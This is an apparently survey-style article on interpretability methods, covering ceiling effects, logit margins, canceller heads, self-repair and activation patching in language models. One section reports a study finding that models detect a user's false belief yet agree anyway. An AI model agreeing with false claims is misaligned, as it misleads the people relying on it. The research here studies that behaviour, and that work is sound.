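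Accuracy on addition was already zero, so it could not fall even if these heads affected the task. But the log-probability of the right sum also fell, by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the two tasks was not reliably larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$, and 0.274 in a larger rerun), so there is little evidence that the five heads are specific to copying. The log-probability also had room to change in the copying task, where accuracy was near-perfect. GPT-2 Small nearly always ranked the right word first, but it typically gave that word a probability of only about 44%.

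### Sycophancy near a ceiling

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. The prompts stated an answer to a trivia question and asked "Am I correct?" Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers, then ranked them again using statements that the model had to judge true or false, with no user opinion given. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40–87%, whereas chance would produce about one shared head. Pandey concludes that these heads signal that a statement is wrong, and that a sycophantic model registers the error and agrees anyway.

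Some of the causal evidence is strong. Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the sycophancy rate from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on true-or-false questions (69% to 70%). In other models, Pandey removed the sycophancy direction (the average difference in activations between prompts with wrong and right beliefs) from the residual stream. This raised the rate from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. The rate had plenty of room to rise in all of these cases. The accuracy control is less convincing in Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% both before and after the heads were removed. That is chance level for true-or-false questions, so the test could not show a loss of ability.

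Pandey also reports interventions that failed to change behaviour, and attributes several of the failures to ceiling effects. One set tested agreement with opinions that have no right answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". Pandey zeroed the heads that ranked high for all three of sycophancy, factual judgement and opinions, using 200 prompts per model. The last column shows the effect minus that of zeroing random heads.

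| Model | Heads zeroed | Agreement rate before | Change in rate | Change in margin | Change in margin, minus random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 4 | 0.93–0.95 | −0.020 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 0.58–0.65 | +0.035 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 | 0.27 | −0.065 | −0.17 | −0.28 |

In Gemma, the margin moved towards agreement while the rate of agreement stayed about the same. A plausible reason is that Gemma already agreed on most prompts, so few answers were left to change. This can't explain why the rate fell slightly, but the fall of 2 points is only four prompts and may be chance.

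Qwen3-8B agreed with every opinion, so its rate couldn't rise. The margin has no ceiling, but it hardly moved either (the confidence interval runs from −0.01 to +0.13). The last column shows a large negative number because zeroing random heads raised the margin by about 0.5. So the chosen heads seem to have little net effect on Qwen's opinions. Neither the rate nor the margin changed reliably in Llama-3.1-70B, which is also informative because its rate could easily have moved in either direction.

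Zeroing the heads reduced agreement in Llama-3.3-70B, but it moved Gemma's margin toward agreement. Saturation can't explain this difference, because it can hide a shift but can't reverse the sign of a margin change. Pandey therefore doesn't claim that the heads have one consistent role in agreement with opinions.

The same problem affects the main result on factual beliefs. Qwen3-8B agreed with the user's false belief every time, and removing the sycophancy direction left the rate at 100%. The rate could still have decreased, although Pandey writes that it had no room to. Zeroing the shared heads lowered it by 61 points, whereas the same kind of edit raised Gemma-2-2B's rate by 53 points. Starting at 100% could explain the lack of change only if removing the direction would otherwise have made Qwen more sycophantic, as it did the Gemma and Llama models. Overall, the evidence that the same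 heads matter for sycophancy and factual judgement is better than the evidence that they do the same thing in every model.

Llama-3.3-70B was sycophantic on only 3.5% of prompts, and mean-ablating the shared heads raised this by 3 points. Pandey also attributes this null result to the low baseline, but removing the sycophancy direction raised the rate by 27 points from the same baseline, so it had room to rise. Ablating the heads either had little effect or shifted the margins without pushing many of them over the threshold.

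Differences in baseline also make it hard to compare effects between models. Meta trained Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B from the same base model. The older version had a sycophancy rate of 39%, and removing the direction raised it by only 10.5 points. Pandey infers that the newer training reduced sycophancy but left the mechanism in place and easier to influence. A percentage point means different things at the older model's baseline of 39% and the newer model's 3.5%, but converting the rates to log-odds roughly corrects for this. The increase is then 0.4 for the older model and 2.5 for the newer one, so the effect grew by more than the percentages suggest.

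In another test, Pandey ablated all attention heads and then restored the shared ones in order of rank. Restoring one head in Phi-4 raised sycophancy from 1% to 41%. In Mistral-7B, restoring the shared heads moved the margin from −1.43 to −0.87, but the model still never agreed with the user. The heads' effects on the margin might still be similar in the two models, because the ablated Phi-4 may already have been close to the threshold. Pandey gives no margins for Phi-4.

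### Answers at chance despite informative margins

In the opposite case, a model's margins distinguish right from wrong but its answers don't. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, 2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one error. The model answered "YES" every time, so it scored 50%.

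Its margin between "YES" and "NO" was nevertheless higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 88.7%. A linear probe on the activations reached 96.4%. But all the margins were positive. Villuri and colleagues measure this as the mean margin divided by its standard deviation, $\mu_m / \sigma_m$, which was +4.6. When they moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9 logits, accuracy rose to 81%. They fitted the threshold on 29 logical structures at a time and tested it on the thirtieth, so the improvement doesn't come from fitting the test items.

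Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They reduced the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82%, while the AUROC of the margin barely changed. A smaller offset was already present before instruction tuning, so training the model to please users did not create it.

The "verdict" that the probe detects is only partly logical. Of the 600 invalid conclusions in the main test, 527 just switched a statement between positive and negative, which often makes a sentence less plausible by itself. A probe on activations from prompts without the premises still reached an AUROC of 82%. When the invalid conclusion instead swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, that probe fell to 59% while the one with premises stayed at 92%, so the model does seem to use the premises in those cases.

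The problem is largely confined to the smallest model.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to "YES" or "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUROC of the margin | 88.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| AUROC of the probe | 96.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

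The 8-billion-parameter model does worse than the 4-billion one in free text because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Restricting it to those two words fixes the problem, and fitting a threshold brings no further improvement, so the threshold is not the cause. The probe's advantage over the margin also shrinks from 7.6 points to about 1 in the larger models, so nearly all the information the probe extracts from them is already in their output scores.

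To test whether the offset explains differences between prompts, Villuri and colleagues combined five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, such as "YES" and "NO", the rank correlation between accuracy and the size of the offset was −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance.

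This correlation is partly built into the design. Half the conclusions are valid, so a model whose margins all fall on one side of zero scores 50%. The pooled figure also mixes models of different ability. Better evidence comes from comparisons within a model. Between configurations, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUROC did. In Qwen3-4B, fitting a threshold for each configuration cut the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2, so most of that model's sensitivity to the wording came from where the threshold lay.

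A fitted threshold doesn't always help. In the other 30 configurations, the labels were arbitrary, for example "B" for valid and "A" for invalid. With these labels and one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of just 3%, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. When Qwen3-0.6B had to track an ant's position through four to six moves on a grid, it again answered "YES" every time, but the AUROC was only 54% for the margin and 58% for the probe, both only slightly better than chance.

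Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, has terms for this distinction. *Sensitivity* is how well an observer's evidence separates two kinds of case, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $H$ is the share of yes-cases that get a yes, $F$ is the share of no-cases that get one, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The sensitivity $d'$ is not the logit difference $d$. For a model that always says "YES", $H$ and $F$ are both 1 and $z(1)$ is infinite, so $d'$ is undefined. The answers alone can't tell a model that detects nothing from one with a badly placed threshold.

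This limit affected *Represented but misread* (2026), which had models judge whether texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so a shift could have gone undetected. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the model's answers were not nearly uniform at either share.

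### Designing a test that can detect an effect

Researchers should report the margin and the rate together, ideally with the spread of margins before the intervention. They can then use that spread and the average shift to predict how many answers should flip. If the prediction is far off, the shift probably differs between prompts. For example, when Wang (2026) lowered the average margin in one small Pythia model by 0.14 nats, accuracy rose by 8.4 points (*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*).

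The margin cannot replace the rate, because it usually compares two tokens at one position and a model that writes freely may produce neither. Qwen3-8B produced neither in 113 of its replies. A component that shifts a margin from 10 to 6 has a causal effect on the margin, but it does not cause the answer on that prompt.

An unchanged rate at a ceiling or floor is not evidence that a component has no effect. If the margin also stays the same, the evidence for no net effect is much stronger. Similarly, unchanged performance on a control task can show that an intervention is specific only if the model performs above chance on that task.

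Prompts near the decision boundary are the most informative for testing behaviour. Researchers can find them by computing margins beforehand and selecting prompts whose margins are about as small as the effect they expect. For a shift of 0.25 logits, like the one in Gemma's opinions, that means margins within about 0.25 of zero. A flip on these prompts shows that the component can change the answer in a close case. But such prompts may be unusual, so researchers also need a representative sample to measure how often it does so in ordinary use.

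## Why can removing a component that matters leave the output unchanged?

Measuring the margin avoids the ceiling problem, but even the margin can stay the same when researchers remove components that matter. They may have removed some components that raise the margin and others that lower it, so the effects cancel. Later components may partly compensate for the loss. Or another component may be able to produce the answer by itself. Researchers can't distinguish between these causes with one ablation, but the causes lead to different results when researchers remove components separately and together, or change one gradually.

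### Components that push in opposite directions

In the IOI circuit, some heads raise the score of "Mary" and others lower it. Wang looked for the same pattern in the heads that small Pythia models use to infer a rule from examples. Each prompt contains four labelled pairs of numbers and a fifth pair to label, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". In this example, a pair is labelled A if its sum is greater than 7, so the correct next token is A. The label depends on a comparison like this one in Wang's hierarchical task, and on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 in the modular task. Wang tested three models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on both tasks, for a total of six settings.

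Wang used separate prompts for each of three steps:

1. **Selection, on 192 prompts.** Wang computed each head's direct logit attribution and subtracted what the head contributed when the labels of the examples were in random order. This isolates the part that depends on the labels. Wang kept the heads where this part was statistically significant, and added those with the largest total contribution in either direction.
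2. **Validation, on 200 pairs of prompts.** The prompts in a pair ask about the same numbers but demonstrate different rules. Wang patched one head's output from the first prompt into the second, let it reach the output only directly, and divided the change in the margin by the change from switching the whole prompt. Heads that scored at least +5% are *writers*, which support the right label, and heads that scored −5% or lower are *cancellers*, which oppose it.
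3. **Held-out test, on 500 prompts.** Wang kept the two groups fixed and zeroed the writers, the cancellers, or both.

The six settings have 54 writers and 27 cancellers in total, counting a head twice if it qualifies in both tasks. The table shows the held-out test results, with margin changes in nats.

| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without cancellers | Accuracy without both |
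|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

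In the first row, removing either group of heads alone shifts the average margin by 0.25 to 0.29 nats, but removing all 14 heads leaves it where it was. Someone who ran only the second experiment would wrongly conclude that these heads have no influence on the answer. How closely the two effects cancel depends on the type of ablation. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, removing both groups lowered the margin by 0.17. But the two groups had opposite effects in all six settings under either method.

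The cancellers don't seem to depend much on the writers. If they only reversed what the writers added, removing the cancellers would do nothing once the writers were gone. In the first row, removing them after the writers still raises the margin by about 0.25, nearly as much as in the intact model. Across the settings, the effect of removing both was within 0.09 nats of the sum of the separate effects.

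Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the modular task with the 410M model, removing both groups raised accuracy by 8.4 points even though it lowered the average margin. This can happen because accuracy depends only on how many margins are above zero. Suppose that, of ten margins, one rises from −0.1 to +0.1, another falls from 3.0 to 1.4, and the rest stay the same. The average falls by 0.14, but the model gets one more answer right.

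The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence than the changes in the margin, because the models barely do the task. If the numbers and rules were drawn uniformly, a model that always gave the label for "condition not met" would score 61% on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular one, better than most of the figures in the table. Removing heads could raise accuracy just by making the model give that label more often. Replacing the writers with their averages raised accuracy on the modular task in all three models, which suggests this may be happening, because the gain is hard to explain if the writers mainly help the model apply the rule.

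Whether a head opposes the right answer also depends on the task. In the 410M model, removing the hierarchical task's cancellers lowered the right word's score by 1.56 logits when the prompt asked for antonyms, so those heads support the right answer on that task. When the prompt asked for capital cities, removing the cancellers from either task raised the right answer's score by 0.14 to 0.23 logits.

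### Why a model might contain heads that lower the right answer

Callum McDougall and colleagues described one possible reason, *copy suppression*. They found a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of words from the prompt when earlier components predict them too strongly. According to Wang, this improves the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often it is right.

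For example, suppose earlier components give a copied word a probability of 95% in contexts where it is right only 80% of the time. The model's average loss in training, treating everything else as one alternative, is

$$-0.8 \ln 0.95 - 0.2 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.64$$

A head that lowers the word's score by 1.56 logits brings the probability down to 80% and the loss to 0.50. Training would favour such a head, even though it lowers the right answer's score in four cases out of five. Researchers who test the model only on prompts where copying is correct, as in the IOI task, will find that the head always lowers the right answer's score. It isn't clear that Wang's cancellers serve this purpose. Their strongest effects depend on the content of the prompt, which is consistent with copy suppression but also with other explanations.

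Suppression can also directly help a model choose the right answer. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how Pythia models learn the IOI task. Early in training, the models prefer the name that occurs twice. After 2,000 steps, the 160M model chose the right name in only 32% of prompts, even though its predictions of ordinary text were still improving. This was partly because a set of heads copied the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages raised the margin in favour of the right name by 0.18 to 0.80 logits in four models.

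A head that lowers the repeated name's score develops later. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted this head's final weights into the early versions of three models, the transplant produced 35–68% of the margin's total improvement over training. Here the copying heads hurt and the suppressing head helps, because the repeated name is the wrong answer. The effect of a position in the prompt can also reverse during training. Replacing the activation at the second mention of the repeated name raised the 160M model's margin by 0.95 logits early in training and lowered it by 4.12 at the end.

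A score that adds up contributions hides this opposition. If a group of heads adds a total of $P$ to the margin and subtracts a total of $N$, the sum is $P - N$. A group that adds 5 and subtracts 4.8 therefore gets the same score, 0.2, as a group that adds 0.2 and subtracts nothing. Adding up absolute values instead gives $P + N$, which shows the size of the contributions but not their direction.

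Ranking individual heads by absolute effect has a similar problem. In Wang's hierarchical task, the 20 heads with the largest absolute effects in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. In the modular task, the top 20 included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. A researcher who used this ranking to find the heads that do the task would mostly have found heads that oppose the right answer in the hierarchical task and heads that support it in the modular task. Reporting $P$ and $N$ separately avoids both problems.

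### Later components that respond to the loss

Removing a head can change what later components do, as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit show. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, when it completed 1,209 factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by its *direct effect*, which is its direct logit attribution for the top word. They also measured it by the layer's *total effect*, which is how much that word's score changes when the layer is resample-ablated and every later layer can respond.

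The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and several late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the top word lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss.

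The IOI study suggested that such backups come from *dropout*, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that training itself occasionally breaks components and so rewards robustness.

They also describe two ways in which a component could have no total effect. Let $u$ be an input, $x$ a component that normally equals $u$, and $f$ what a later component adds, so that the output is $y = x + f$. With *erasure*, the later component always cancels $x$ ($f = -x$), so $y$ is zero whether or not $x$ is present. With *self-repair*, the later component acts only when $x$ is missing. In that case $f = u$, and otherwise $f = 0$, so $y$ stays at $u$.

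Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual statements to ordinary training text. They use the term self-repair for any compensation, including the end of erasure, and measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the right word's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

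Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Part of it didn't involve later heads or MLPs at all. Before applying the output matrix, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows:

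$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the original logit is 15 and $S/S'$ is only 1.02, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 subtracts $0.51$ from the logit, but the rescaling adds $0.30$. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5, even though nothing in the network has taken over from the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that this figure is rough.

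Another part of the self-repair came from neurons that normally erase some of a head's effect. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head ends both effects, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron of this kind made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But different neurons did this on different prompts. In the smallest Pythia model Rushing and Nanda tested, no neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16% of cases. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

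They also consider an explanation that would make this less surprising. Several heads in a model may be able to do the same task, with the earliest one doing it and then signalling that it is done. Removing that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the task instead. Consistent with this, the backup name movers began to copy names when they received the input that the name movers normally get. But some basic heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to have backups.

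### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that the later components counteract the earlier one all the time and ablation merely stops this. Removing a component can't show whether this is right, because it compares only two states. A component that responds in proportion to the signal and one that switches on when the signal disappears could look the same. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually.

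They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact, and the researchers kept only pairs where the model got both right. In each model they identified a *core*, one or two MLP neurons that support the right answer on both kinds of statement. Let $a(x)$ be the activation of such a neuron on a prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on the other prompt of the pair. The researchers set the neuron to

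$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it has the midpoint, which doesn't distinguish the true statement from the false one, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the other prompt.

Setting the core to $\lambda = -1$ reverses its signal, which is twice as large a change as removing it. This lowered the margin by 52.7% to 56.6%, depending on the model, and Ahmad and colleagues describe that drop as the core's share of the total effect. If the effect is roughly linear, though, removing the signal by setting the core to the midpoint would lower the margin by only about a quarter. Even with the core reversed, the models still favoured the right answer on average.

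Conventional ablations also correspond to values of $\lambda$, but the researcher doesn't choose those values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement amounts to $\lambda = -2$, which pushes the activation past its value on the false one. Zeroing it on the false statement amounts to $\lambda = +2$, which exaggerates the normal signal instead of removing it. Zero ablation removes exactly the difference between the two statements only if the midpoint of their activations is zero. Mean ablation comes closer on average, but $\lambda$ still varies from one pair to the next.

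To find components that respond to the core, Ahmad and colleagues searched the models' weights for neurons and other directions that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false" or "fake". They measured each direction's contribution $E$ at several doses. It is the amount by which the margin falls when the direction takes its value from the other prompt of the pair, with the core set to the mirror-image dose there. A positive $E$ means that the direction supports the right answer. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

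$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant is what the direction contributes independently of the core, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with negative $\gamma$ is a *counterweight*, which works against the core's signal, and one with positive $\gamma$ is a *relay*, which passes the signal on. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

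Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model, which raises the score of "false", is an example. On true statements it contributed −0.771 logits at $\lambda = 1$ and +0.024 at $\lambda = -1$. The line through these two points has

$$\gamma = \frac{-0.771 - 0.024}{2} \approx -0.40, \qquad \text{own} = \frac{-0.771 + 0.024}{2} \approx -0.37$$

In the normal model, the neuron therefore lowers the margin by 0.77, of which 0.40 is its response to the core. Setting the core to the midpoint would remove that response, so the neuron would lower the margin by only 0.37. Someone who saw only the ablation would think the neuron had raised the margin by 0.40 logits, when it had only stopped counteracting the core. The slope is also about −0.40 on false statements.

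The line also accounts for components that seem to become active only after an ablation. If own is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, the direction contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$. Its response to the core is the same throughout, even though it looks like a backup that was inactive before the ablation.

The table extends the line for the Mistral neuron to stronger doses.

| Dose $\lambda$ | Measured contribution | Predicted by the line |
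|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.77 | (used for the line) |
| −1 | +0.02 | (used for the line) |
| −3 | +1.09 | +0.82 |
| −5 | +1.49 | +1.61 |
| −7 | +1.44 | +2.41 |

The response levels off, and Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1, the range of activations that occur naturally. They fitted their lines at three doses and then tested them at $\lambda = \pm\frac{1}{2}$, where the typical error was 9% of a direction's range. This supports a gradual response over a sudden switch, but the test could miss some kinds of curvature because it compares a prompt at dose $\lambda$ with its partner at the mirror-image dose. If the core's influence simply adds to a direction's other inputs, any quadratic part of the response is the same in both and cancels.

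The weights give some independent support. A direction tends to respond more strongly when the core's output aligns more closely with its input weights (a rank correlation of 0.73). This alignment predicts the strength of the response but not whether it opposes the core. Most of the directions also responded the same way in the base models, so instruction tuning didn't create the effect.

In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, 7 of the 10 heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all 7 were counterweights. That fits the idea that backup in this circuit is mostly existing opposition ending, but it leaves three heads unexplained. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, whereas Rushing and Nanda estimated 30% of a head's direct effect. The two figures measure different things, and swapping one neuron's value probably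 changes the length of the residual stream less than removing a whole head.

These results don't establish that self-repair has a single explanation. The researchers chose the 81 directions for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different among other components. The main experiments also cover only one task, with a one-word answer. The results do show that an apparent repair can consist of components doing what they always do, and that researchers can test for this by changing a signal in steps.

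### When either of two components is enough

Redundancy, unlike compensation, doesn't require a later component to change what it does. Suppose components A and B each add 2 to the margin when active, the rest of the model contributes −1, and the model is right if the total is above zero. This is an OR gate, like the one in Heimersheim and Nanda's explanation of patching.

| Active components | Margin | Answer |
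|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | Right |
| Only A | 1 | Right |
| Only B | 1 | Right |
| Neither | −1 | Wrong |

An ablation starts in the first row and removes A, which leads to the third row. The answer there is still right, so A appears unnecessary. Patching a clean value into a corrupted run starts in the last row and restores A, which leads to the second row. The answer becomes right, so A appears sufficient. Both results are correct.

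In this example, removing A still lowers the margin from 3 to 1, so we can tell from the margin that A matters. But when components are redundant, even the margin may not change. If A and B both feed a later neuron that reaches its maximum as soon as one of them is active, removing only one leaves the margin unchanged.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version of this mismatch. The theorem concerns an idealised model in which components simply add to the residual stream and a linear function of the total decides the answer. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be how active component $i$ is on prompt $x$, and $\beta_i$ how much one unit of it changes the score. Take two prompts with opposite answers, $x_A$ with a positive score and $x_B$ with a negative one. On $x_B$, the score changes by

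$$\text{patching from } x_A: \quad \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big)$$

$$\text{ablating:} \quad -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

Patching measures the difference between a component's activity on the two prompts, while ablation measures its level on one of them, so either method can show a large effect when the other shows none. A component with an activity of 5 on both prompts has no effect when patched but a large one when removed. If a component is active only on $x_A$, removing it on $x_B$ has no effect, but patching in its activity from $x_A$ has a large one.

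Khemais also constructs cases in which patching any single component flips the answer but removing any single one doesn't. In the simplest case, the score is the sum of two components, each equal to 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching one component's $x_A$ value into $x_B$ gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which flips the answer. Removing one component from $x_B$ gives −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged.

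Redundancy, the explanation Khemais gives, is only part of the reason. Patching also changes the component by 1.5, from −0.5 to 1, while ablation changes it by only 0.5. The same mismatch on $x_B$ occurs with a single component if the score is that component plus a constant of −0.5. Redundancy matters on $x_A$, where removing one of two components still leaves a score of 1, but removing the only component would flip the answer.

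The idealised model leaves out compensation, so patching and ablation can disagree even in a network that doesn't compensate for the removal. In real transformers, however, an MLP takes the output of the attention heads in its own layer as input, so removing a head also changes what the MLP adds. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the idealised model's predictions got worse as this interaction got larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. Khemais first saw a clear threshold between ablations that the idealised model described well and those it didn't, but 25 further ablations didn't confirm it.

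### Removing components in combination

Removing two components separately and then together can often distinguish these causes. The table shows how the margin would change in four invented cases.

| What A and B do | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 2 and B independently subtracts 2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| A adds 2 and B responds by subtracting 1.4 | −0.6 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
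| A adds 2 and B adds 1.4 only if A is missing | −0.6 | 0 | −2 |
| A and B each supply 2, but a later neuron passes on at most 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Removing A alone gives the same result in the second and third cases, even though B opposes A in one and replaces it in the other. Removing B from the intact model shows which case applies. In the last case, only removing both A and B reveals anything.

There are too many combinations of components to test them all. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and a redundant group may have more than two members. To narrow the search, researchers can remove the components already known to matter and look for others whose removal now has a larger effect than before. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this method to Gong and colleagues.

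The problem is less severe for finding circuits because the repair is incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so those few still stand out when compensation hides part of their effect. Moderately important components are more likely to be wrongly included in the circuit or left out, particularly if the model compensates for some of them much more than for others.

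## Can an intervention work for a reason other than the one claimed?

Patching can change the output just as researchers predicted even when the model doesn't normally use what they patched. The risk is greatest when they patch a single direction instead of a whole component, because the patch can then combine values that never occur together in a normal run. With ablation, researchers can make the opposite error and miss a component that matters.

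To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers change only how far the activation extends along $v$. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

$$\tilde{h}_B = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

A common way to find $v$ is *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains $v$ so that the patched model answers as if the patched property had come from the other prompt. The training objective depends only on the output, so any direction that produces the right answer satisfies it.

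### Waking a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a direction can mislead. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and is $(1, 0)$ on prompt A and $(-1, 0)$ on prompt B. The first number differs between the prompts, so a probe could read it to tell them apart, but no later component uses it. The second number determines the output, but it is zero on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *disconnected* and the second *dormant*. The table shows what happens when we patch from A into B.

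| What we patch | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |

Patching either number alone has no effect, but patching along their sum changes the output. The prompts differ along this direction because of the first number, and the patch spreads that difference over both. This sets the second number to 1, a value it doesn't have on either prompt.

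Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the two names, and trained directions to encode whether the repeated name came first or second. One direction was in the layer 8 MLP (counting from zero), and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads, which write this information, and the name movers, which use it, but the original circuit study found that the MLP contributes little. It has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations are disconnected from its output.

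| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Share of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

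Patching the learned MLP direction nearly halves the preference for the right name, while patching the whole MLP slightly increases it. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output directly, eliminates most of the effect. The residual stream direction passes both tests.

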